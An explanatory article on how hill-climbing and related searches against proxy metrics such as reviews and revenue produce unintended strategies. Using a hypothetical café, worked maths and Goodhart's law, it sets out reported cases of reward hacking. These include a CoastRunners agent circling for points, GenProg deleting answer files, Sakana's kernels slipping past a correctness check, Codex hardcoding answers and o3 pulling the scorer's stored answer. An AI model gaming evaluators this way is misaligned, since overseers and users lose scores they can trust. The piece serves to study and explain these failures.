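# Unintended strategies from local search against proxy objectives such as reviews and revenue

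## What local search and proxy metrics are

Local search improves something by trial and error. A program starts from an existing version, makes a small change, measures the result and keeps the change if the measurement went up. Engineers schedule deliveries, adjust websites and train neural networks this way, partly because the method needs only a way to make small changes and a number to compare before and after.

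That number usually stands in for something harder to measure. A shopkeeper may want customers who keep coming back for years, while the software that adjusts the shop's prices uses only this week's takings. Raising the takings often helps the shopkeeper too, but sometimes the search settles on behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted. AI researchers call this "specification gaming" or "reward hacking". It is closely related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target.

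### A café that adjusts itself

Simple software runs a hypothetical café. It controls a few settings, such as the price of a coffee, the number of baristas on a shift and when the payment screen shows a review request. Each week it changes one setting, keeps the change if the café's score for the week rises, and otherwise restores the old setting. The owners chose this score, perhaps the average star rating or the week's revenue, when they installed the software.

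A real café with an AI manager opened in Stockholm in April 2026, but it works differently from the hypothetical one. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) describes an AI called Mona that handles everything from hiring staff to ordering supplies. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported sales of a little over $5,700 since the café opened. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, a language model that can reason about an order before placing it. Mona is therefore closer to a planning agent, a system that works out the consequences of actions in advance. The hypothetical café's software tests each change by making it, without predicting the effects first.

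Its whole procedure fits in five steps:

1. Run the café for a week on its present settings and record the score.
2. Pick one setting and move it by one notch, for example by adding 50 cents to the price.
3. Run the café for another week and record the new score.
4. If the new score is higher, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop once no single change raises the score.

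Hill-climbing is the simplest form of local search. Birzeit University's lecture slides *Local Search Algorithms* (2026) compare it to hiking in thick fog, where the hiker feels the ground, steps towards the steepest rise, and stops when no step leads uphill.

The hill in the metaphor is the landscape, which is the score of every possible combination of settings, pictured as height over a map. Suppose the café had only two settings, with these invented scores:

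| Price of a coffee | 1 barista | 2 baristas | 3 baristas | 4 baristas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3.00 | 60 | 58 | 50 | 44 |
| €3.50 | 57 | 61 | 62 | 59 |
| €4.00 | 48 | 56 | 66 | 70 |
| €4.50 | 40 | 49 | 63 | 68 |

Two combinations are neighbours if they differ by one notch on one setting, so a move goes up, down, left or right in the table. Say the café starts at €3.00 with two baristas and scores 58. If the software first tries a shift with one barista, the score rises to 60 and the software keeps the change. The search then ends, because that square's only two neighbours score lower, at 58 and 57. The café has reached a local optimum, which Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* defines as an assignment of values that no possible successor improves. The global optimum, the best combination in the whole table, is €4.00 with four baristas, which scores 70.

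If the software had tried the price rise first, it would have moved to 61, and from there the only uphill moves lead through 62 and 66 to 70. A more thorough version, steepest-ascent hill-climbing, tries every neighbour and then moves to the best one. It would have found that route, but the trials would have taken several more weeks. The outcome also depends on where the search begins, so programmers often rerun it from random starting points and keep the best result.

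The stuck café is also on a ridge. Adding a barista lowers its score from 60 to 58 and raising the price lowers it to 57, but doing both raises it to 61. Lecture slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, compare this to a place where steps north, east, south and west may all go down while a step northwest goes up. Software that changes one setting at a time never takes the northwest step. On a plateau, or flat stretch, a change such as a new menu typeface leaves the score the same, so the result doesn't indicate which way to go next.

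In a real landscape, a rainy week can make a good idea look bad, and the effect of a change can shift over time. Said (2016) lists several such shifts in *Four pitfalls of hill climbing*, an essay on product design. A new feature may attract customers only while it is new. Customers may dislike a change for a month and then come to prefer it, so a short trial would reject it. Copying a dominant competitor can work until the two products are indistinguishable. Said also thinks people overreact to these problems, since a product has many dimensions and one that has peaked on one of them can usually still improve on another.

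### Relatives of hill-climbing

Several better-known methods share the café's basic habit of moving from what it has towards something nearby that scores higher.

Gradient ascent changes all the settings at once, each in proportion to how steeply the score rises along it. In the notation of *Computational Intelligence* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998), the value v<sub>i</sub> of a setting X<sub>i</sub> becomes v<sub>i</sub> + η ∂h/∂X<sub>i</sub>, where h is the score and η sets the step size. The method needs a slope to follow, so the score has to vary smoothly, and a café's score rarely does. Gradient ascent can move diagonally, which makes it less likely to get stuck on ridges. Engineers train most neural networks with gradient descent, which uses the same method to reduce a measure of error.

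Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates, discard the low scorers, and create replacements by random mutation and by mixing the settings of two survivors. A chain of 200 cafés would work similarly if its weakest branches copied its strongest, with small errors. Mixing is the main difference from hill-climbing, because a new candidate can differ greatly from both of its parents.

An A/B test shows two versions of a product to random halves of its users and compares the results. A company that runs one test after another, keeping the winner each time, is hill climbing. Both versions run in the same week, so the weather affects them equally, unlike in the café's before-and-after comparison. People still choose which ideas to test, and most of those ideas may not work. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online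 experiments, report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. Occasionally an idea produces a very large gain. In 2012 a developer at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tried out a longer title line for advertisements, an idea that had sat in the backlog for more than six months. Revenue rose by 12%, enough to set off an alarm meant to catch bugs, and the change was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

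In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards whatever earned more. Unlike in the café, a reward may arrive many steps after the action that earned it, so the algorithm has to spread the credit over a whole sequence of actions. The algorithm also differs from the café in deliberately trying actions that look worse, to learn more about them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes optimisation broadly enough to cover all these methods, as any search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher reward, whether or not it reaches an optimum.

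The café's rule has recently become popular again with AI agents that write code. In the "Karpathy loop", named after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a program, measures it, and keeps the edit only if the score improves. According to Fortune (2026), Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, left such a loop running overnight, and it ran 37 experiments and produced a 19% performance gain. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used a strict version that tested one idea per experiment, automatically reversed any change that failed to improve the score, and stopped after about 15 failures. Its acceptance rule is pure hill-climbing, but its proposals come from a language model that can read the test data and reason about it, whereas the café's software only nudges a setting.

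### The true objective and the proxy

The true objective is what a system's owners or users want, whether or not anyone can measure it. For the café, it might be a place that people enjoy, that treats its staff decently and that is still open in ten years. The proxy metric, or proxy, is the measurable score that the search increases instead.

A proxy is normally a sensible choice when it is made. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A score is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The paper gives the example of a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and a designer might use average speed as the proxy because, with typical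 human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Star ratings also qualify if, among cafés with ordinary human managers, the better ones tend to have more stars. The definition does not require the correlation to hold for behaviour that the base policy never produces, and a search may well lead to such behaviour.

People use a proxy instead of the true objective mostly because a search that makes changes every week needs a new measurement every week. Kohavi, Tang and Xu advise companies to choose a criterion that they can measure within a week or two and that still predicts long-term goals, and they call finding one the hard part. Technology companies often have a long-term measure of success, a "north star" metric, but *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes such metrics as often noisy and slow to react. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found that the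 more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less well it picked up movements in the north star. Cost is another reason to use a proxy, since counting stars or adding up receipts is nearly free, while finding out whether customers are glad they came would take interviews and someone to turn the answers into a number.

The café's two candidate scores have different gaps. An average star rating leaves out:

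- customers who never write a review, including those who saw the queue and left;
- what the good impression cost, in free pastries or extra staff;
- how the baristas fare;
- whether a reviewer would give the same rating a week later, or ever comes back.

Revenue leaves out:

- costs, so a busy week can lose money;
- whether customers were pleased with what they paid for;
- people who could no longer afford the place, so long as the others spent enough to make up for them;
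- next year's revenue, which this year's prices may be eating into.

Switching from revenue to profit closes the first gap in that second list but not the others. Kohavi, Tang and Xu reject profit as a criterion for experiments because a company can increase it in the short run by raising prices and end up worse off later. They think revenue alone is no better for a search engine, since it could lead to filling the site with advertisements. Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience.

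### Unintended strategies and gaming

An unintended strategy is behaviour that scores well on the proxy in a way the designers did not foresee or want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward rather than the learning algorithm, which had found an effective way to raise the bottom face. As an example of a surprising solution that was good, they cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished experts and proved pivotal. In their view, such solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell good ones from bad ones.

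Gaming, the narrower term, means raising the proxy while the true objective stays the same or falls. Suppose the café's software moves the review request from the moment of payment to just after the first sip, and the average rating rises from 4.3 to 4.5 while the coffee, the service and the customers stay the same. This is a mild case of gaming. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly, counting it only when the true reward falls below what the base policy achieved. The café's change does not meet that definition, because the coffee and service are no worse than before.

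Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy makes this possible. They call a proxy and a true objective "hackable" if one way of behaving can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

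A proxy metric rises whether a system gets better at the intended task or games the metric, so detecting gaming requires a second measurement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) took one for coding agents working on kernels, the low-level routines that do a program's heavy computing. It found reward hacking in 32% to 55% of 38 test cases, depending on the agent.

None of these definitions refers to what the system wants or understands, and "gaming" here does not imply intent. The café's software holds a list of settings and last week's score, but has no concept of a review. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) makes the same point with a computer model of competing laboratories. The simulated scientists never cheat, but methods get worse and false discoveries multiply over time, because sloppy methods yield publishable results faster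 and laboratories that publish more have their methods copied more often. The process needs only variation and a rule about what to keep, with "no conscious strategizing" required.

Language-model agents plainly represent something about the task, so the question of understanding is harder to dismiss, but the definition of gaming applies without settling it. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents to raise the scores of published scientific models and saw severe gaming on 5 of 12 pilot tasks, including edited evaluation scripts and hardcoded outputs. They note that none of this requires malicious intent, because research code often lacks fixed data splits or a clear definition of its own metric. However, what the agent proposes also matters. Askarbekuly and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in the same loop, where each had to use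 an error-filled transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited. In each of its three runs, Codex wrote between 19 and 41 memorised verse numbers into its program, and it reached an error score about a tenth of Claude Code's. Claude Code memorised no answers, although the loop's rule would have kept such an edit just as readily.

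## How hill-climbing arrives at a strategy nobody intended

Suppose the café's owners have chosen reviews as the score, and one of the software's settings, m, is the number of staff-hours a day spent asking customers for good reviews instead of serving. At the start, m is zero. During each of these hours, a barista walks between the tables, asking how everything was and mentioning how much a five-star review would help.

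Two invented formulas describe the effect, with m as the number of hours spent soliciting reviews. Customer benefit, the true objective, is V = 50 + 4m − m², and the review score is P = V + 8m. The score therefore reflects customer benefit, but each hour of soliciting also adds eight points beyond any change in that benefit.

The 4m term is there because a little of this helps customers. A barista who goes round the tables finds cold coffee and wrong orders and fixes them. The m² term is the harm done by taking staff away from the counter. Each extra hour does more harm, because the first comes out of a quiet afternoon and the sixth out of the lunch rush.

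| Hours of soliciting (m) | Customer benefit (V) | Change in V | Review score (P) | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | | 50 | |
| 1 | 53 | +3 | 61 | +11 |
| 2 | 54 | +1 | 70 | +9 |
| 3 | 53 | −1 | 77 | +7 |
| 4 | 50 | −3 | 82 | +5 |
| 5 | 45 | −5 | 85 | +3 |
| 6 | 38 | −7 | 86 | +1 |
| 7 | 29 | −9 | 85 | −1 |

The software tries one hour, which raises the score from 50 to 61, so it keeps the change. It continues this way up to six hours. At seven, the score drops to 85, so it goes back to six and stops. Each of the six changes it kept raised the score, but customers gained only from the first two. The next four left them worse off, at 38, compared with 50 before the software was switched on.

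The software does not take V as an input, so it cannot detect that after two hours P rises only because of the asking, and no longer because customers are happier.

The owners might miss it too. After two steps they have good evidence that soliciting reviews works, because ratings are up and customers are better off. The third hour lowers customer benefit by only one point, from 54 to 53. If the owners get nervous at four hours and run a proper survey, they will find customer benefit at 50, where it began, and may conclude that the review score has risen by 32 points without harming anyone.

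The trades also get worse as the climb goes on. The sixth hour adds one point to the score and takes seven from customers, but the rule also accepts this change because it only checks whether the score went up. The owners would probably have refused a proposal at the outset to move six hours a day from the counter to pestering people, but nobody ever proposed it. The software got there in six small steps, comparing each week only with the one before.

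The harm to customers depends on how strongly soliciting moves the reviews. If b replaces the 8, then P = V + bm. V equals 54 − (m − 2)², which is highest at two hours. The slope of P is 4 − 2m + b, which reaches zero at m = 2 + b/2, so P is highest there. The search therefore overshoots the customers' best point by b/2 hours, and they lose (b/2)² points. With b = 2 they lose one point and still end up better off than they started. With b = 4 they lose 4 points and are back at 50. With b = 8 they lose 16. Doubling the bias quadruples the loss, which is one reason a slightly biased score can work well for years while a somewhat more biased one does not.

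No step in any of this requires a plan to deceive, although people who choose the café for its stars will be misled.

### Cases from games and simulated evolution

The best-known real case is from 2016, when OpenAI was training reinforcement-learning agents on video games, including the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that this score would reflect the race well enough. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and drove in a large circle, timing each pass to hit them as they came back. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into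 other boats and went the wrong way.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets in CoastRunners as a badly designed shaping reward, meaning points that a designer gives along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. They note that shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that the agent loses as many points for going back as it gained for going forward, so driving in a circle earns nothing. CoastRunners didn't meet this condition because it gave points for every lap.

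Evolutionary algorithms have a longer record of unintended strategies, most of which researchers used to share by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions. One concerns the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994, built from jointed blocks and controlled by small neural networks. Sims wanted them to move over land and rewarded their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some added a somersault to keep going. Selection could plausibly have reached this strategy in small steps, because a slightly taller body picks up slightly more speed as it falls. Each bit of extra height therefore raises the score, much like each hour of soliciting. Sims eliminated the trick by letting each creature settle before the measurement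 began.

Lehman and colleagues think exploits like this are so common because a loophole is often easier to reach than the intended result. A tall body that falls over is easier to find than one that walks by moving several limbs in the right order.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller set the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and the score rewarded stopping the plane with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They created a force so large that the number storing it in the simulator rolled over to zero, and the simulator then scored these violent landings as perfectly gentle.

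One case in the collection looks like deliberate fraud. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to climb again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared and to copy quickly otherwise.

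Ofria then made the test inputs random, to match the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so many of them passed the test by chance. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. A person who behaved like these organisms under inspection would be lying, but here selection was enough to produce the behaviour without anyone intending it. Mutants that happened to halt on the original test inputs survived, and the rest were deleted.

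Researchers submitted these stories because the results were surprising, so the stories can't show how often this happens. But Lehman and colleagues say that the most common type of surprise in digital evolution is likely a gap between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

### Cases from AI-driven program search

In newer systems, a language model proposes the changes. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces starting from ordinary hill-climbing. To find a network with many links and no triangles, a simple search would add or remove one link at a time. AlphaEvolve instead evolves programs that construct such networks or search for them. A language model writes variations on the better programs, and an evaluation function scores the results.

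The user supplies the evaluation function and AlphaEvolve cannot edit it, but Georgiev and colleagues still encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was checking a condition only at certain points. For example, if a curve has to stay above zero everywhere but the checker tests only a thousand points, a curve that dips below zero between those points will pass. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming, because it is what such systems directly optimise.

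Google DeepMind also studied outside users of AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, and describes reward hacking as "a frequent failure pattern". One mathematician found that the system had defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Another said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. An automated reviewer screened each experiment for known loopholes before it started, but new ones still turned up during the runs. The mathematicians also found new results with the tool and published several papers on them. As in the café, the same process produced real and false gains, and the users had to work out which was which.

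In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to translate routines from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics chips. The system then evolved the kernels for speed. The reward was a short running time, provided that a check found the output correct. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported the claimed speed-ups and, soon afterwards, that outsiders had failed to verify them. Sakana admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in its scoring code, which sometimes let it escape the correctness check.

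Sakana's researchers returned to the problem that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a revised system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard test set for AI-written kernels, and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Each task used only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel could also succeed by fitting only that configuration. The team then built a sturdier benchmark, on which the search still found real improvements, with kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's.

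Researchers still use Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 kernels, with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it as a comparison for 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest kernel marked correct, checked it for gaming, and moved to the next-fastest if it failed that check. Starting with the fastest makes sense because a kernel that skips the work will usually be among the fastest.

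### Backchaining to local search

All these cases became clear only afterwards. *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment* (adamShimi, 2020) describes a way to check whether a behaviour that has not happened yet could occur. adamShimi credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with teaching the technique. Researchers start from the feared behaviour and work backwards, looking for a situation in which ordinary training, moving by small improvements, would lead to it. This helps them decide whether the problem deserves worry, and it replaces the question people naturally ask, which is how they would cheat in the machine's place.

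The worked example is a system trained to maximise how long its camera sees a friend called Tom smiling. The obvious cheat is to put a photograph of Tom smiling in front of the lens. adamShimi argues that local search could well settle on this. Once the photograph is in place, almost any small change makes the score worse, so the cheat is probably a local optimum. Keeping the real Tom smiling takes much more complicated behaviour, so the search probably ends at the photograph from a large range of starting points.

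Being a local optimum explains why a search would stay with the photograph, but not how it would get there, since a robot earns nothing for carrying the photograph halfway to the camera. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because whether two behaviours are neighbours depends on what the search is changing. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, not the robot's movements directly, and one small adjustment to those numbers can produce quite different behaviour.

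The exercise gives clearer answers for the café. Pestering customers passes, since the table above shows the path to it. Buying praise also passes if the software controls discounts, because it could start by offering ten cents off to anyone who shows the barista a good review, then raise the discount to twenty. Threatening customers who complain fails. A café that had frightened all its critics into silence might keep a perfect average, but making the barista slightly menacing would mostly bring one-star reviews, and the software would undo the change after a week. The software can't arrive at fake reviews, because none of its settings produces them.

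If no path turns up, adamShimi suggests three possible explanations. A path may exist that nobody has thought of. There may be no path, or only a very improbable one, in which case the behaviour might appear only after a complete change in how AI systems learn. Or the worry may not concern a specific behaviour of a trained system, in which case the technique doesn't apply. So failing to find a path is weak reassurance, while a path that someone can write down step by step is much stronger evidence that the danger is real. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that the method had exposed confusions in several concepts, including wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal.

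### Exploits on the far side of a valley

The example of the threatening barista suggests a general objection. Many exploits work only when complete, and a half-built one scores worse than honest behaviour. A search that accepts only improvements would reject the half-built versions and so never reach the complete one. If most serious exploits are like this, hill-climbing should be safer than the anecdotes suggest.

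The objection is largely right for the café's software, which moves one setting by one notch, but it weakens quickly for other kinds of search. In the case of Feldt's aircraft controller, the exploit lay across a valley of worse scores. Braking harder puts more strain on the pilot and scores worse, until the number overflows. A search that began with a gentle brake and pressed slightly harder each time would have turned back before that point. The evolutionary search found the exploit almost at once, presumably because it began with many different candidates, some of which already braked extremely hard.

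When the search changes programs, a single step can change behaviour drastically, so the search can reach a new strategy without a series of gradual improvements leading up to it. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one set of experiments, it scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the test gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers.

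Only one member of a population needs to make such a jump. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate parent selection, so that later candidates inherit the hack and the rest of the search is nearly worthless.

The most informative test comes from work on memory in language models. A model processing a long text stores information about every token (a word or piece of a word) in a KV cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve short programs that choose which tokens to discard. The score measured how well the model could still answer questions about the text. In two of their runs, the best program scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding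 88% of the tokens, compared with 95.7 when nothing was discarded.

The result was suspiciously good. The program was meant to rank the tokens and return the top few, but an edit had removed the five characters that shortened the list, so it returned every token. The evaluator had never checked how many tokens came back. With the characters restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

Poudel and colleagues already knew of a much better design, which scored 84.5 on the same test and used a different set of signals to judge which tokens matter. They ran four searches of 500 iterations each from a distant starting design, and none found it. A separate run of 1,500 iterations briefly entered the better family of designs and then drifted away. A valley separated the searches from the good solution, while the cheat was one small edit away. Valleys block exploits as well as improvements, so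 they protect against gaming only if the exploits are farther away than the honest improvements. Lehman and colleagues' experience suggests that the exploits are often closer.

The experiment is also a reason not to be too confident in the usual replies to the objection. The four searches varied the number of separate populations, the size of the populations and the randomness of the language model's edits, but none crossed the valley. The run with the most random edits scored only 20.6. Bigger steps and more candidates make crossing a valley more likely, but most big steps land somewhere bad. Poudel and colleagues leave open the possibility that a stronger language model would have crossed it; theirs was fairly small and ran on local hardware.

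Prior knowledge looks more powerful than either. Poudel and colleagues had reached the better design by reading the literature, choosing new signals and restarting from a program that scored about 91, at a slightly milder setting, before any evolution. Evolution then added about 0.2. Georgiev and colleagues found that a small hint helped in a similar way on a problem about Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. On a grid of q² points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q of them. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q<sup>3/2</sup> was possible, without saying how. It immediately found sets that left out points on that scale, and eventually matched the known result.

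People also add intermediate rewards on purpose to help a search that is stuck. One of the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' paper was trying to cover a set of points with as few planes as possible, and the search was stuck because a near miss scored no better than a bad attempt. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for almost covering the set with five planes, but the mathematician pointed out that in this kind of problem the 99% case is very different from the 100% case. Partial credit is a shaping reward, like the targets in CoastRunners, and it may lead the search to something other than the intended goal.

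A language model's knowledge can help a search find exploits, just as it can help with mathematics. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel and compared the kernel's output with a known correct answer. o3's code traced back through the running program to find the answer the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. Half of this exploit would have scored nothing, so a search making blind one-character edits would have had no gradual improvement in score to guide it. A language model that knows how Python programs are structured can write the whole exploit at once, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring code will then keep it.

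## Why a metric stops tracking the goal once it is optimised

In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly set targets for the money supply as a way to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and in most countries the one for the chosen measure had deteriorated most.

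The economist Charles Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it for control purposes. He called this "Goodhart's Law". Many people know it from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes his original remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

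Strathern's version of Goodhart's law leaves out "tend to", and taken literally it is false. Sprinters train to lower their stopwatch times, and they do run faster. So it matters which targets fail, how badly, and after how much optimisation.

### Four ways the link breaks

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, argued in the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then defined them more carefully. The mechanisms often occur together but have different causes.

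In regressional Goodhart, the score is partly error, so choosing the highest score also means choosing a large error. Suppose the café's software tries a new menu each week and keeps the one with the best rating. That menu is probably better than most of the others, but it probably also benefited from luck, such as sunny weather or an unusually cheerful group of customers. Its rating will probably drop next month even if the menu stays the same. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four mechanisms and also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same.

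Extremal Goodhart occurs when a search leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The café's owners may have noticed that customers are happier when service is faster, but every wait in their records was between two and six minutes. Software that minimises the wait could cut it to ten seconds by having the baristas pour coffee before anyone orders, and the records contain no data on how customers feel about lukewarm coffee they did not order. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the relationship was curved all along, but the ordinary data covered too narrow a range to show it. In the second, a different process takes over beyond some point, as it does when the baristas start pouring in advance. In Garrabrant's example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his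 height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

In causal Goodhart, the search raises the proxy by changing something that does not affect the goal. Customers often name a barista in their review after a friendly chat, so the number of names is a fair sign of friendly service. The software cannot control friendliness, but it can print baristas' names in large type on receipts. More reviews then name a barista, although the service is no friendlier. Soliciting reviews likewise raises the number of reviews without improving the service.

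Someone choosing which of fifty existing cafés to buy could still use the number of names, because choosing a café doesn't change how its reviews came about. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem disappears when people select among existing cases instead of intervening. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example at the time, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical one about reward models. These programs learn to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

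Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goal. If a bakery knows that the software keeps any pastry that has a good first week, it can send its best croissants that week and cheaper ones afterwards. If the owners pay baristas a bonus for every five-star review, the baristas may ask relatives to write them. Manheim and Garrabrant call the bonus case a cobra effect, after a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

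Goodhart's original law mostly belongs under this heading, because people subject to a target have a reason to change their behaviour. Goodhart adds that authorities who have announced a target want to show that they have met it, so they may tolerate manipulation even when they notice it.

The café's software is not an adversary in this sense, because it has no goal apart from the score the owners gave it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* likewise considered the models in its experiments too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but warned that later models might. In METR's 2025 test, o3 came much closer to being an adversary when it wrote code that fetched the stored answer from the scoring system.

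### What a score of 4 is worth

The regressional case can be worked out exactly. Let V be the true value of a setting, and let its score be P = V + e, where e is error. Suppose V and e are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone draws a setting at random and it scores 4. (A local search does not draw settings at random, which may change the figures.)

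The expected true value is 2, because the true value V and the luck e have the same distribution and add up to 4, so each is half the total on average. An even split is likely because large values are rare on a bell curve. A true value of 2 with luck of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a true value of 4 with no luck.

Less of the score is luck when the errors are smaller. If the true value V has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of b, the expected true value for a score of P is P/(1 + b). For a score of 4, that is 3.2 if b is 0.25 and 0.8 if b is 4.

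The higher score is still the better bet, since a setting that scores 4 is worth 2 on average and a setting that scores 2 is worth 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the errors can discount the score with Bayes' rule. The café's owners could also run the winning setting for another month. If the error came from the weather, the second month's expected score is 2. But some errors repeat, for example if people from the office next door give everything five stars.

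In practice, errors may also depend on the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that for very high scores the factor of one half becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of V, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. If V varies more than the error, this factor is always positive, so pushing the score up still raises V. If the error varies more, the factor can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so a score of 4 predicts a true value of −1. A negative covariance means that whatever inflates the score also tends to make the café worse, as the later hours of soliciting did.

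### Why the tails of the error matter

Suppose the software that computes the café's score has a bug that adds 20 points in one week out of a thousand, whatever the settings. A score of 4 still means an expected true value of 2, which is well above average. But ordinary quality and luck almost never add up to 20, so a score of 20 almost certainly includes the bug's 20 points. Quality and luck together then came to about zero, so the expected true value is 0, which is average and lower than at a score of 4. A search that tries several thousand settings will almost certainly run into the bug and keep whichever settings it was testing at the time.

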